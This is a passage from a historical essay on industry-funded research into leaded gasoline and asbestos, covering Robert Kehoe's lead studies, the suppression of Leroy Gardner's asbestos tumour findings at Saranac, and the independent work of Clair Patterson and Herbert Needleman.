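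In subjects on the larger doses, lead in the urine, blood and body kept rising for as long as the dosing lasted, without reaching a balance. Only the subject on the smallest dose, 0.3 milligrams a day on top of a normal diet, showed almost no response. He accumulated about 12 milligrams in a year and a half, which was of borderline statistical significance. Kehoe concluded from this that a healthy young adult could swallow about 0.5 milligrams a day for life without storing a significant amount.

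That is a lot to conclude from one person. If the 12-milligram gain was real and continued at the same rate, the subject would have added 320 milligrams of lead in 40 years. Kehoe put the average concentration in bone at about 20 parts per million, or roughly 200 milligrams in a 10-kilogram skeleton. The dose he treated as nearly harmless might therefore have more than doubled a typical adult's store of lead.

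In 1950 Kehoe moved on to experiments with inhaled lead. Volunteers sat in a chamber and breathed fine lead particles for about 40 hours a week, like factory workers. The lead in their blood and urine rose for some months and then levelled off, because they excreted the excess during their time outside the chamber. Kehoe recognized that this result did not apply to the public, who breathe city air around the clock and have no time to recover.

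So Kehoe tried longer exposures. By May 1966 two men had spent 32 months breathing air with 10 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, in sessions that had reached 12 hours a day, six days a week, and the lead in their urine had not increased. Averaged over the whole week, this was an extra 4.4 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly two to three times the average level in the air of Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Cincinnati. This is evidence that city air did not quickly raise the amount of lead in healthy men's bodies. It couldn't show anything about children, and it couldn't show effects on the brain because Kehoe was measuring lead and not its effects. He planned to start again at a higher concentration to find the danger point, so he did not yet have a safe limit for the air the public breathed. In the same document he declared that leaded gasoline presented no hazard to public health.

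### The threshold of 80

Kehoe's threshold was 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, which is roughly a blood lead level of 80 micrograms per decilitre. Kovarik traces it to the experiments on volunteers. By Kehoe's own account it also rested on decades of cases among lead workers. The experiments showed how blood lead rises with absorption, and the cases showed the level at which people became ill. He wrote that neither he nor his colleagues had seen a case of lead poisoning begin below 80, and that this held even for infants. (Kovarik gives a separate figure of 60 for children.)

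This depended on Kehoe counting as poisoning only signs or symptoms that a skilled doctor could detect and attribute to lead. A child who had become slower at reading would not have counted, and no amount of clinical experience would have shown that such cases were being missed. Kehoe knew that lead could interfere with the making of haemoglobin, but he thought such effects were reversible. He conceded that doctors might one day recognise effects they could not yet identify, but he saw little reason to worry about them.

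The figure of 80 served as a standard for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980, when American workplace regulators began lowering the level at which employers had to remove workers from exposure. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that American health officials now intervene when a child's level reaches 3.5. It also reports that 2% of children in American screening programmes in 1972–75 exceeded even Kehoe's standard of 80, though these programmes may have concentrated on children at high risk, many of whom had eaten paint.

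### Comparison groups that carried industrial lead

A comparison group is supposed to show what people are like without the exposure. If its members are exposed too, the study will underestimate the effect, and their raised lead levels will look natural.

Kehoe twice found lead in comparison groups that may have had their own sources of exposure. The first group was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead. Kehoe took the lead in them as a sign that it was a normal part of the body, but critics at the 1925 conference questioned his results. To answer the objection that the plant had contaminated these workers, he tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. He also found lead in their dishes. Needleman notes that the villagers cooked in and ate from this pottery, and that Kehoe brushed the finding aside.

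A third problem, harder to see, was that lead in the chemicals, instruments and air of ordinary laboratories raised every reading, including the baseline. The geochemist Clair Patterson later avoided this contamination by using an ultra-clean laboratory, and showed that natural levels were far lower than Kehoe believed. By one estimate, the blood lead level before industry was 0.016 micrograms per deciliter, which would make Kehoe's threshold about 5,000 times the natural level.

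Kehoe deserves little blame for the laboratory contamination, which other lead researchers of the time also missed. He deserves more blame over the dishes, because he had measured them himself. A rival laboratory would have had good reason to repeat the study in a village without lead-bearing pottery, but no rival had the money.

Kehoe's evidence that exposure was not rising had a similar weakness. He reported that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the 1940s despite growing traffic, and credited cleaner coal burning. Needleman points out that the early samples came from industrial sites more often than the later ones, which alone may explain the fall.

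### The Kehoe paradigm

At the 1925 conference Kehoe promised that if anyone showed that leaded exhaust was an actual danger to the public, distribution would be "discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Under this principle, which the historian Alan Loeb calls the Kehoe Rule and Nriagu calls the Kehoe paradigm, use continues unless someone proves harm.

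The rule is partly sensible, because nobody can prove that a product is absolutely safe, and a government that demanded such proof would have to ban nearly everything. But the rule protects the public only if somebody is looking hard for harm and is free to report it, and here the seller paid for most of the research. Loeb, whom Nriagu quotes, argued that Ethyl could not lose. If the additive was harmless, the company had behaved responsibly, and if it was harmful, proof would take decades and sales would continue in the meantime. The promise also had no legal force, and Kehoe never said how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

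Nriagu goes further and argues that the industry funded research mainly to generate uncertainty. That fits the 1970s, when an industry spokesman argued that ignorance was a reason for more research but not for strict limits. It fits Kehoe poorly, because he said that no other problem in air pollution had been studied so intensively or "with such definitive results". For forty years the industry relied on a confident claim of safety, and it had less need to create doubt while nobody was producing strong evidence against that claim.

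Officials took the lack of evidence of harm to mean that leaded gasoline was safe. In 1928 the Surgeon General urged New York City to lift its ban. In 1936, when about 90% of American gasoline contained the additive, the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop disparaging it and declared it "entirely safe to the health of motorists and the public", as The Nation recounts. When a proposal came up in 1959 to raise the maximum dose to 4 millilitres per gallon, the Kettering Laboratory wrote a memorandum on the health aspects, and the Public Health Service published an abstract of it.

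### Randolph Byers and the poisoned children

Most research on lead in children came from hospital doctors describing severe cases. According to *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of that research, nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted lead paint by 1934 because of such reports. Doctors generally assumed that a child who survived lead poisoning had recovered.

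In 1943 Randolph Byers, a paediatric neurologist in Boston, and the psychologist Elizabeth Lord published a study that challenged this. They followed up 20 children whom doctors had treated for lead poisoning, usually from chewing paint, and sent home as recovered. Nineteen were doing badly at school. Many had roughly normal intelligence scores but could not concentrate, had trouble with shapes and drawing, or behaved impulsively. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it could not prove that lead was the cause.

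The obvious next step was a larger study that included children with less lead in their blood. Byers later said that the Lead Industries Association, the producers' trade group, instead threatened him with a million-dollar lawsuit. This was a cruder way to control the research agenda than anything done at the Kettering Laboratory, and there is no sign that Kehoe took part. *Cater to the Children* (2000), a history of the industry's conduct over lead paint, argues that the industry was well placed to protect children because it sponsored research and collected and distributed information, but that it put its economic interests first.

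Twenty-three years after Byers and Lord published their study of children with lead poisoning, Kehoe wrote that no mild form of lead poisoning was "known or believed" to cause permanent damage. He did not mention the study, though he could have argued that the children's poisoning had not been mild.

### What the laboratory did for workers

Kehoe's work on factory safety was much better. He found that tetraethyl lead enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs and gut, and estimated the lethal doses. On his advice, Ethyl stopped selling the concentrate to filling stations and sold it only to refineries, so people handled it in far fewer places. Every sales contract included his rules on protective clothing, air-supplied respirators, tank cleaning and medical checks.

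Campbell reports that no case of tetraethyl lead poisoning had occurred in the mixing operations at American and Canadian refineries under these rules. The claim comes from his own staff and leaves out the plants that made the compound, but if it is even roughly true, safety had improved greatly since 1924. Kehoe took the rules seriously. During the Second World War he searched for one missing drum of the fluid, which had gone to the atomic bomb project. A general in Washington told him that it was in good hands, but he gave up only after appeals as high as the office of the army's chief of staff had failed.

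From 1947 he also ran one of the first full-time graduate courses in industrial medicine, and 125 people had earned degrees or certificates by the mid-1960s. Many later ran medical departments in large companies or government agencies, so the training both improved factory medicine and spread his views on lead.

Campbell was sure that the safety record explained why no specific laws governed the handling of the fluid, and she meant this as praise. But protecting a few thousand workers from a concentrated poison did not show whether traffic exhaust was harming children, and the success made Kehoe more believable on both subjects.

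### Did Kehoe believe it?

Kehoe probably believed what he said. He broke with the Lead Industries Association over lead paint, which he considered indefensible because small children put things in their mouths. A man who simply said what the lead industry wanted would not have done that, although Ethyl did not sell paint and lost nothing by his position. According to Ashe, Kehoe also turned down a full-time job at Ethyl that would have made him a millionaire many times over.

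His private writing matches his public statements. In 1965 a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper on natural and contaminated levels of lead. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, yet advised the editor to publish, because the issue could not be "swept under the rug" and the paper's faults would be plain to everyone. Someone hiding a danger would have had good reason to recommend rejection. At the Senate hearing a year later, he admitted that few people would be as certain as he was, and said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive.

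Kehoe was right about his experience, but he had spent four decades checking his conclusions against data from his own laboratory, using comparison groups he had chosen and a definition of poisoning he had helped write. If he was sincere, replacing him with a more honest man would have changed little, and the remedy was a second laboratory that did not depend on industry money.

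## Asbestos companies learn of the dangers and withhold findings, 1898–1964

The asbestos companies never controlled the research on their product as fully as the lead companies did. Independent doctors and factory inspectors had described asbestosis in print by the 1920s, and by 1949 a British government doctor had published figures linking asbestosis to lung cancer. But the companies owned the results of the experiments they paid for, and in the most important case they kept the cancer findings out of print.

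The earliest official warning came from two of Britain's women factory inspectors. In their report for 1898, Adelaide Anderson described a works where people sifted and mixed asbestos with no ventilation and almost no attempt to keep down the dust. Her colleague, Miss Deane, added that the particles looked "sharp, glass-like, jagged" under a microscope and that breathing them had injured workers. A year later the physician Montague Murray diagnosed what Tweedale and Hansen's *Protecting the workers* calls the first fatal case of asbestosis. A government enquiry later heard about the case, which attracted little interest.

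In *Too little, too late?*, the historian Bartrip (1998) warns against reading too much into these remarks, and he thinks others have judged the inspectors with hindsight. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades in the 1898 report, and it took up less than six lines of the following year's 536-page report. An 891-page textbook on dangerous trades mentioned it once, in a chapter by Anderson. When the inspectors looked into asbestos again in 1917, they found no new evidence against it, took no action and did not publish the results.

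Insurers acted sooner. Lemen and Landrigan (2017), in *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, date the first refusals to cover asbestos workers to shortly after 1918 and attribute them to the cost of the workers' illnesses. The practice was probably a little older and based on less evidence. In 1918 the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman reported that companies declined these workers because of "assumed health-injurious conditions", a phrase quoted in *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast from a law firm that represents asbestos victims. Insurers could act on suspicion because turning a worker away lost them only one premium, whereas the inspectors thought they needed proof before restricting a trade.

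Doctors began supplying that proof in the 1920s. Nellie Kershaw worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, a company that became part of Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos group. In 1922 her doctor diagnosed "asbestos poisoning". She died two years later, and the pathologist William Cooke told the inquest that asbestos particles had scarred her lungs and killed her. He published the case in the *British Medical Journal*. In the United States, a foreman in a Massachusetts weaving department filed the first official compensation claim for asbestos disease in 1927.

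### Merewether and Price survey the factories

In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer told the Factory Inspectorate about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs. The inspectorate assigned Edward Merewether, a doctor who had joined the year before, to find out whether this was a coincidence. He examined 363 people who worked every day in almost pure asbestos dust. They made up about one in twelve of the British industry's workers.

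Merewether found scarring in 95 of them, or 26%. The rate rose steeply with years in the job, reaching about four in five among those with 20 years or more. These figures probably understate the problem, because he examined people still at work, and those who became too ill left the industry. He listed these departures as one reason nobody had noticed the disease earlier. The others were that it developed slowly, that doctors mistook it for tuberculosis, and that the industry was small, with only 3,762 employees at the 1921 census.

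The report was published in 1930, with a second part by the engineer Charles Price on how to remove dust. Merewether thought a certain minimum amount of dust was needed to cause scarring. He expected the disease to decline greatly within about ten years if employers reduced the dust energetically.

### The British rules of 1931

Employers had a legal right to object to new factory rules, so in practice the Home Office, the ministry responsible, negotiated with them first. In July 1930 six inspectors met seven representatives of asbestos firms and set up a committee of two inspectors and three company representatives to work out the details. The Trades Union Congress did not see the proposals until April 1931, after the committee had finished.

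The committee had to decide how much dust was acceptable, but nobody had a reliable way to measure a safe level. Merewether had noticed that few spinners had scarred lungs, so the committee took the conditions in flyer spinning, one method of making asbestos yarn, as its benchmark, the "dust datum". It required ventilation or other controls only where the air was dustier than that.

The datum was slightly weaker than Merewether's judgement, though Bartrip presents it as the committee's acceptance of that judgement. Merewether had written that dust must fall *below* the level in spinning, and that this would prevent the disease from developing fully within an average working life. The committee treated the spinning level itself as acceptable, although Nellie Kershaw had worked in a spinning room. Neither standard guaranteed that a worker would stay healthy after retiring.

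The rules took effect on 1 March 1932. They required exhaust ventilation or breathing apparatus for the dustiest factory work, but they had large gaps:

- Processes no dustier than flyer spinning needed no new controls. The unions asked for the rules to cover all textile processes, and the Home Office refused.
- Work on board ships was exempt, and so was occasional or intermittent exposure.
- Young people already working in jobs that the rules closed to new juveniles could stay in them.
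- The rules covered factories and workshops, so they did nothing for builders who cut asbestos products on site.

Bartrip disagrees with historians who see the rules as late and favourable to the manufacturers. He is right about the speed. Binding rules came four years after a single hospital case, which is fast compared with anything that happened over leaded gasoline. Thomas Legge, by then the Trades Union Congress's medical adviser, praised the asbestos rules as a great advance. He had left the Factory Inspectorate in protest at the government's failure to ban lead paint, so he was unlikely to approve weak rules to please the employers.

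Bartrip's evidence that the rules worked is less convincing. He points out that recorded asbestosis deaths only doubled between 1931 and 1957, to 18, while asbestos imports rose more than sixfold. But asbestosis takes decades to kill, so the 1957 deaths mostly reflect exposure in earlier years, when the industry was much smaller. Doctors later found less severe disease among people who had started work after the rules came in, which is better evidence that the ventilation helped.

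### Trade silence, insurers and the war

American manufacturers faced no national rules of this kind, and some tried to limit publicity about the disease. In September 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, the industry's trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, if the magazine could now publish something on asbestosis. It had held back at his request. Simpson told Vandiver Brown, the attorney for Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive as little publicity as possible.

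Lawyers for sick workers obtained these letters four decades later. The letters are good evidence that two leading companies knew about the disease and wanted less discussion of it, but not that they could stop it. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had published an editorial on the dangers of asbestos in 1928, and even *Asbestos* had mentioned the disease in 1930. Most workers did not read medical journals, though, so silence within the trade could still keep them from learning of the danger.

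Insurers also shaped the research. Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company (MetLife), led a study of American asbestos textile workers that appeared in 1935. Among those with more than 15 years in the trade, 87% had changes visible on X-rays. Lanza's team found that engineering could remove up to 75% of the dust, but thought that removing more would cost too much and that setting a standard was not yet feasible.

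In 1938, the US Public Health Service proposed a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air. It had found three cases of asbestosis below that level, and most of the workers it examined had been in the industry for less than five years. Only 66 had worked in it for more than ten. The investigators called the figure tentative, but several states had written it into their rules by 1942, and it remained the main American guideline for about 30 years. The limit was meant to prevent asbestosis, and a study of such new workers could provide almost no evidence about cancer.

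The Second World War greatly increased the use of asbestos, especially in warships. Philip Drinker, a health consultant to the US Maritime Commission, admitted that "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime". In a study of four naval shipyards, doctors found three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes, and concluded that the work was safe below 5 million particles. Lemen and Landrigan point out that most of the men had been exposed for less than five years, which was too short for much of the disease to appear. The war gave the Navy a real reason to accept more risk, but the study understated that risk, and its conclusion persisted after the war.

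### Gardner's mice

The most important company-funded research took place at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, where Leroy Gardner, the leading American expert on how dust injures animals' lungs, worked. In November 1936 nine companies, including Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and Keasbey & Mattison of Pennsylvania, agreed to fund his asbestos experiments with about $5,000 a year. The terms, quoted in *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, made the results the "property of those advancing the required funds", who would publish them only "if deemed desirable".

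A podcast by plaintiffs' lawyers is not a neutral source, but a 1948 letter from one of the sponsors confirms the main point. In the letter, an executive at Keasbey & Mattison called the laboratory's report confidential and the property of the companies that had paid for it. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995), a memoir and defence of the research by a doctor who later directed the laboratory, says that Gardner needed the companies' permission to publish.

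Gardner was studying scarring, and he found the tumours by accident. By 1943 he had examined 11 mice that had breathed long chrysotile fibres, most of them for between one and two years. He counted tumours in nine, or 81.8%, which was about six times the rate he usually saw in the laboratory's mice. The lawyers' podcast calls all nine tumours malignant, and Schepers says that most of them were. Gardner's handwritten notes, which Schepers prints, are more cautious:

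| What Gardner recorded | Mice |
|---|---|
| A lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| A possible cancer: one mass that might have been an abscess, one "fibrosarcoma?", and one lung tumour with many more masses in the abdomen | 3 |
| An adenoma or similar growth, usually benign | 5 |
| No tumour | 2 |

At most four of the nine tumour cases were cancers, counting the one certain case and all three doubtful ones. But chance is a poor explanation for the total. If one mouse in seven normally developed a tumour, the probability of finding nine or more cases in a group of 11 would be about one in a million.

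The main weakness of Gardner's experiment was that it had no group of unexposed mice living in the laboratory over the same period. For comparison, he had to rely on his experience with mice from other experiments. Those mice may have been younger when they died, and older mice have more tumours. The strain he used was also prone to cancer. Nobody can now check his diagnoses of the mice because the slides disappeared.

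When Gardner reported the tumours to Johns-Manville in February 1943, he recommended leaving cancer out of the report for the time being. He designed a better experiment, with cancer-resistant mice and a proper comparison group, and asked the National Cancer Institute to fund it. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline later took this request as a sign that Gardner did not believe his own finding. Schepers replies, reasonably, that scientists repeat experiments for many other reasons. Gardner evidently thought, as a careful scientist should have, that the result was important enough to pursue but too weak to publish.

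### The sponsors remove the cancer findings

Gardner died in late 1946, before he could run the new study, and left an unfinished monograph on asbestos. The laboratory's acting director sent the monograph to Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had described one of the first American cases of lung cancer with asbestosis. According to Schepers, Lynch advised publishing it unchanged and was puzzled that Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, did not want to release the cancer data.

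In October 1948 Brown sent the sponsors a draft report from the laboratory with his own comments, and invited them to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom on 11 November to discuss it. One reply survives in Keasbey & Mattison's *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948). The executive who wrote it agreed with Brown's comments, called the tumour experiments "inconclusive" and asked for the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumours) to be deleted. He also wanted the report to cover only animals and leave human asbestosis for a separate document.

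Vorwald and two colleagues published the animal research in 1951. Their paper repeated many of Gardner's descriptions of scarred lungs almost word for word but did not mention the tumours in the mice.

These documents prove that the sponsors claimed ownership of the results, and that the cancer paragraph was removed after at least one of them asked for this. Their motive has to be inferred. "Inconclusive" was a fair description of the mouse experiment, and an honest journal editor might have used the same word. But that editor could have asked for a sentence on the missing comparison group, whereas the sponsor wanted all mention of the tumours removed. The companies also had an obvious financial interest in the result. The epidemiologist David Lilienfeld, who reviewed the episode in 1991, considered it suppression, and that seems right even though the science was weak.

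Schepers recounts a 1949 visit to Saranac, when he was a young doctor sent by the South African government to find out whether chrysotile caused cancer. He says he found slides of the mouse tumours and a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers, nine with lung cancer and two with mesothelioma. The chief attorney for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, the Canadian producers' group, had brought the cases to Gardner in confidence. Schepers mentioned them to two doctors who worked for the Quebec mines. They had not heard of these 11 cases, but knew of six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees.

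When Schepers returned to Saranac a month later, the mouse slides were missing from the files, and Vorwald rebuked him for talking. By Schepers's account, Brown then asked him to withdraw the report he had written for his government and, when Schepers refused, flew to South Africa to retrieve it. This part of the story rests mainly on what Schepers remembered more than 40 years later. He also had a personal stake in it, because he thought critics were insulting Gardner's work and his own.

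In 1951 Vorwald finally began Gardner's improved experiment, with 179 mice breathing chrysotile at about the recommended limit of 5 million particles and 181 breathing clean air. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice and 5.5% of the others had tumours, a difference of about seven mice that could easily be due to chance. By the end, according to the laboratory's statistician, the exposed mice had 5.7 times the risk. That would have been much stronger evidence than Gardner's 11 mice, and at a dust level that American officials considered acceptable. Vorwald never published the experiment. Schepers says he urged Vorwald to publish it after Vorwald had left Saranac and his contract with the sponsors no longer bound him.

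Sponsors could also avoid an unwelcome result by asking a narrower question. Owens-Illinois, a glass company, paid Saranac to test whether dust from Kaylo, an insulating material that was 15% asbestos, harmed the lungs. The experiment was not designed to detect cancer. The laboratory killed some of the animals every three months to catch the earliest signs of damage, so few were left by the time cancer might have appeared. In 1955, Schepers and his colleagues published the damage they saw.

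### The part played by Anthony Lanza

After leaving MetLife, Lanza ran New York University's Institute of Industrial Medicine from 1947 to 1960. He also advised asbestos companies and became vice president of the foundation that ran Saranac. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (2014) presents him as a central figure in the suppression of research. According to the article, he fired the researcher W. E. Smith in 1956 for taking an interest in industrial causes of cancer, especially asbestos. A year earlier, W. C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute had complained in a letter that Lanza's lobbying had ended Hueper's field studies of occupational cancer.

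Hueper's letter is good evidence of what he believed at the time, though he was describing an opponent. Schepers remembered Lanza differently. He recalled that Lanza sent him to Saranac to look for evidence on chrysotile and cancer, made Vorwald run the new mouse experiment, and later asked Schepers to finish the report on it.

The two accounts also differ on why Vorwald left the laboratory. The 2014 article says that Lanza was involved in firing him in 1953, and *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, a book review in Times Higher Education, says he was dismissed for confirming Gardner's findings. But Schepers says that Vorwald's five-year contract ran out in 1952 and that Lanza had it extended by a year so that Vorwald could finish the experiment. Vorwald also spent almost three decades as an expert witness for asbestos companies, which makes it unlikely that he was fired for his findings. Schepers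 knew Vorwald well and succeeded him as director, so his account deserves more weight on this point.

### What outsiders could already read

Evidence linking asbestos to cancer was published even though the mouse results were withheld. Lynch published his case in 1935. In 1949 Merewether reported that 31 of 235 people who had died with asbestosis, or 13.2%, had lung cancer. Among people with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust, the share was 1.3%. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the history of cancer research, treats this comparison as an important step towards the proof that came in 1955. The American Medical Association listed asbestos among known or suspected causes of occupational cancer in 1944 and 1949, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* included it in 1952.

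In the 1940s, there was still room for legitimate scientific dispute about asbestos and cancer, although the 2014 article claims there was none, only manipulation by the companies. Autopsies overrepresent unusual cases, so a doctor could reasonably have asked for a study that followed a whole workforce. The missing animal results mattered because the human evidence was incomplete, and a positive experiment would have made a workforce study more urgent.

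The companies could combine the published evidence with their own. Turner & Newall, which owned Keasbey & Mattison, showed Gardner's uncensored report to its head of research. He told management that the link with lung cancer was quite plausible, because he knew of several cases among the company's employees. Doctors who relied on the journals had neither Gardner's mouse results nor the company's list of cases.

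In Quebec, too, the industry delayed the release of the evidence but could not prevent it. Tweedale and McCulloch, in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, write that Canadian producers showed little hesitation in suppressing evidence of the cancers found among chrysotile miners in the late 1940s. Yet W. E. Smith mentioned Canadian cases in a medical journal in 1952. Schepers thinks that a Johns-Manville doctor also wrote up the 11 Saranac cases to get ahead of the South African report. A 1958 study for the mining association counted 19 lung cancers but covered only working miners. By then, Schepers says, the Saranac file held more than 70 cases, many of them retired men.

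Measuring how much asbestos raised the risk requires knowing how many cancers to expect in similar men who had not worked with it, so neither 19 nor 70 shows the increase. Only someone with a complete list of workers, including the retired, could make that comparison. The companies had such lists but did not use them for this. Irving Selikoff's studies of American insulators, which began to appear in 1964, used a trade union's records instead.

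### The South African survey of 1962

Mesothelioma was harder to explain away than lung cancer, because it is rare in people who have not breathed asbestos. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases, and all but one of the patients had been exposed to crocidolite asbestos from the mines of the northwest Cape. Some had never worked in a mine but had lived near one, often as children.

The Pneumoconiosis Research Unit in Johannesburg, where some of this research had begun, then surveyed the mining districts with partial funding from the industry. By 1962 it had found asbestos disease in people whose only exposure came from living near the mines. The unit did not publish the survey. Historians generally blame pressure from the mining companies and from a government that wanted to protect their exports, but how much each contributed is harder to show.

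This was worse than the deletion at Saranac, where the sponsors could at least argue that 11 mice with no comparison group proved little. The South African survey concerned people who were still breathing the dust, and it might have shown how common the disease was, which a collection of hospital cases could not do. One of the doctors, J. C. Wagner, kept collecting cases and presented 120 at an international congress in 1963, so other scientists knew about the cancer. Families near the mines were much less likely to hear about it, and factory ventilation would not have protected them.

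McCulloch and Tweedale find in *Double Standards* that by the 1960s Turner & Newall and Cape Asbestos, British companies that owned some of the South African mines, had a sophisticated knowledge of asbestos disease from their operations in Britain. The companies made little attempt to apply it in South Africa, where the mines and their surroundings were exceptionally dusty.

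## Independent scientists measure the damage, 1955–1983

The geochemist Clair Patterson found out how much lead was in the environment because it kept getting into his samples. In 1948, as a graduate student in Chicago, he began trying to measure the lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium slowly turns into lead, so the lead in a rock can show how old the rock is if we know what lead was there at the start. Iron meteorites contain almost no uranium and have kept the solar system's original lead, but they have very little of it, and dust in the laboratory contaminated the samples. Patterson spent about five years improving his methods before he arrived at an age of about 4.5 billion years, as his fellow student Tilton (1998) recounts in *Clair Cameron Patterson*.

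### Measuring lead without adding any

In his laboratory at Caltech, Patterson filtered the air, purified the water and acids, and made people wear gowns and masks. He also ran blanks, going through the whole procedure without a sample to measure the lead that came from contamination. Lead has four stable forms, or isotopes, and their proportions vary from one ore deposit to another. Patterson added a known amount of one isotope to a sample and measured the new proportions with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. He used the shift in proportions to calculate how much lead the sample contained. The original proportions also gave him a clue to where the lead had come from.

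A US government fisheries laboratory found 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, which suggested that canning less than doubled the lead. In 1980 Patterson and Dorothy Settle reported 0.3 nanograms in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned, nearly 5,000 times as much. Contamination probably accounted for almost all the lead the government laboratory had found in fresh tuna, and made the solder in the cans look almost harmless.

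Patterson began studying pollution through his work on the oceans. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were releasing about 80 times as much lead each year as was settling on the sea floor. A year later he and another colleague showed that deep seawater contained three to ten times less lead than surface water. Most elements show the reverse pattern, so the result suggested that the extra lead was recent and came from above. Isotope measurements pointed to cars as the source. According to Caltech's *Lead*, a 1965 summary of his findings, lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen had identical proportions of isotopes, while lead from prehistoric sediment off California had different proportions.

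### Typical and natural levels

Most experts in 1965 thought that industry had at most doubled the lead in people's surroundings. In a paper that year, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man", Patterson argued that the average American body contained about 100 times its natural amount. He said that his opponents called a level "normal" because it was common, and then assumed that it was natural and therefore safe. He proposed calling such levels "typical" and keeping "natural" for the levels that existed before people began polluting. These are his estimates of how much lead a person absorbed each day:

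| Source | Natural (micrograms) | Typical city dweller (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Smoking a pack and a half of cigarettes | None | 10 |

Patterson and Robert Kehoe disagreed about the first column, for which Kehoe had no reliable measurements. The disagreement did not arise from Patterson exaggerating current exposure, since his figures for modern food and air were lower than Kehoe's.

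Patterson had no direct measurements for that column either, so he inferred it from barium. The human body and organisms earlier in the food chain absorb barium much less readily than calcium, so the ratio of barium to calcium is about 100 times lower in people than in rocks. Lead should behave similarly, but the ratio of lead to calcium was about the same in people as in rocks. Patterson concluded that people had about 100 times too much lead. This turned out to be an underestimate. When his group later measured 1,600-year-old Peruvian skeletons, it found that modern people had 700 to 1,200 times as much lead in their bones, while barium had not changed.

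His claims about health had less support. He wrote that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult", but he had no studies of sick people. He argued that blood contained 0.25 parts per million of lead on average, uncomfortably close to the 0.5 to 0.8 at which doctors recognised poisoning. He also argued that harm probably increased gradually with dose rather than starting at a threshold. These were good reasons to look for harm at lower levels, but they didn't show that it was occurring.

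Toxicologists reacted angrily. One called the paper "rabble rousing" and cited an international meeting at which 15 countries had agreed that lead in people had not changed significantly in 20 years. Even if true, that did not answer Patterson, who was comparing modern people with people who lived before industry. He made his case to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Asked if it was logical to classify lead levels as natural, typical or contaminated, he replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." Kehoe had testified a week earlier.

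### Lead in polar ice

Snow that never melts preserves a record of the air, so Patterson used Greenland's snow to measure past lead levels. His team worked in a sloping shaft 1,000 feet long and 300 feet deep. They wore plastic suits, cut blocks from the walls with acid-cleaned tools, and sealed the blocks in drums within moments. Each sample was about 50 litres of melted snow, because the oldest layers contained so little lead.

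Murozumi, Chow and Patterson report in *The Possibility of Measuring Variations in the Intensity of Worldwide Lead Smelting* that lead in the snow increased about fourfold between 1750 and 1940, then doubled or tripled. Sea salt and dust did not increase, which ruled out the obvious natural explanations. Smelters caused most of the earlier rise, and leaded gasoline was the main new source after 1940. The team roughly estimated that 75% of the lead in gasoline became long-lasting particles in the air, compared with 1% of the lead that went through a smelter.

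Other researchers challenged the record in 1975 and 1977 by reporting high natural lead in ancient ice. Ng and Patterson, in *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, checked this by chiselling similar cores layer by layer from the outside in. In the Greenland cores, lead fell from about a million nanograms per kilogram on the surface to as little as 1.4 at the centre. The high readings had come from contamination during drilling and handling. Patterson's team also made smaller mistakes of this kind. It first found a roughly tenfold increase in lead in Antarctic snow, but Tilton reports that later work with better blanks lowered the estimate to twofold. The Greenland result held up, and by 1991 scientists had found that lead in Greenland snow had fallen by a factor of 7.5 in 20 years, as countries cut the lead in gasoline.

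### Needleman's study of children's teeth

The ice showed where lead had gone but not how it affected people. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist then working in Boston, wanted to find out whether lead affected children who had never seemed ill. A blood test at seven could not show how much lead a child had swallowed at two, but milk teeth store lead as they grow. They also fall out at about the age when schools can start testing children.

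Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They gave psychological tests to some of the children whose teeth had the most or the least lead, and published the comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. The examiners did not know which group a child was in. The 58 children in the high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the 100 in the low-lead group. The high-lead children also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing.

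Families with more lead in their homes may differ in other ways that affect IQ, so the researchers examined 39 other variables and adjusted for the five that seemed most likely to matter: the mother's age and education, the father's social status, the number of pregnancies, and the parents' IQ. The difference remained. Teachers, who did not know the lead results either, rated more than 2,000 of the children on traits such as distractibility and the ability to follow instructions. The share with poor ratings rose step by step with the amount of lead in their teeth. Such a pattern is stronger evidence of harm from lead than a difference between two groups, though an unmeasured difference between families could still have caused some of it.

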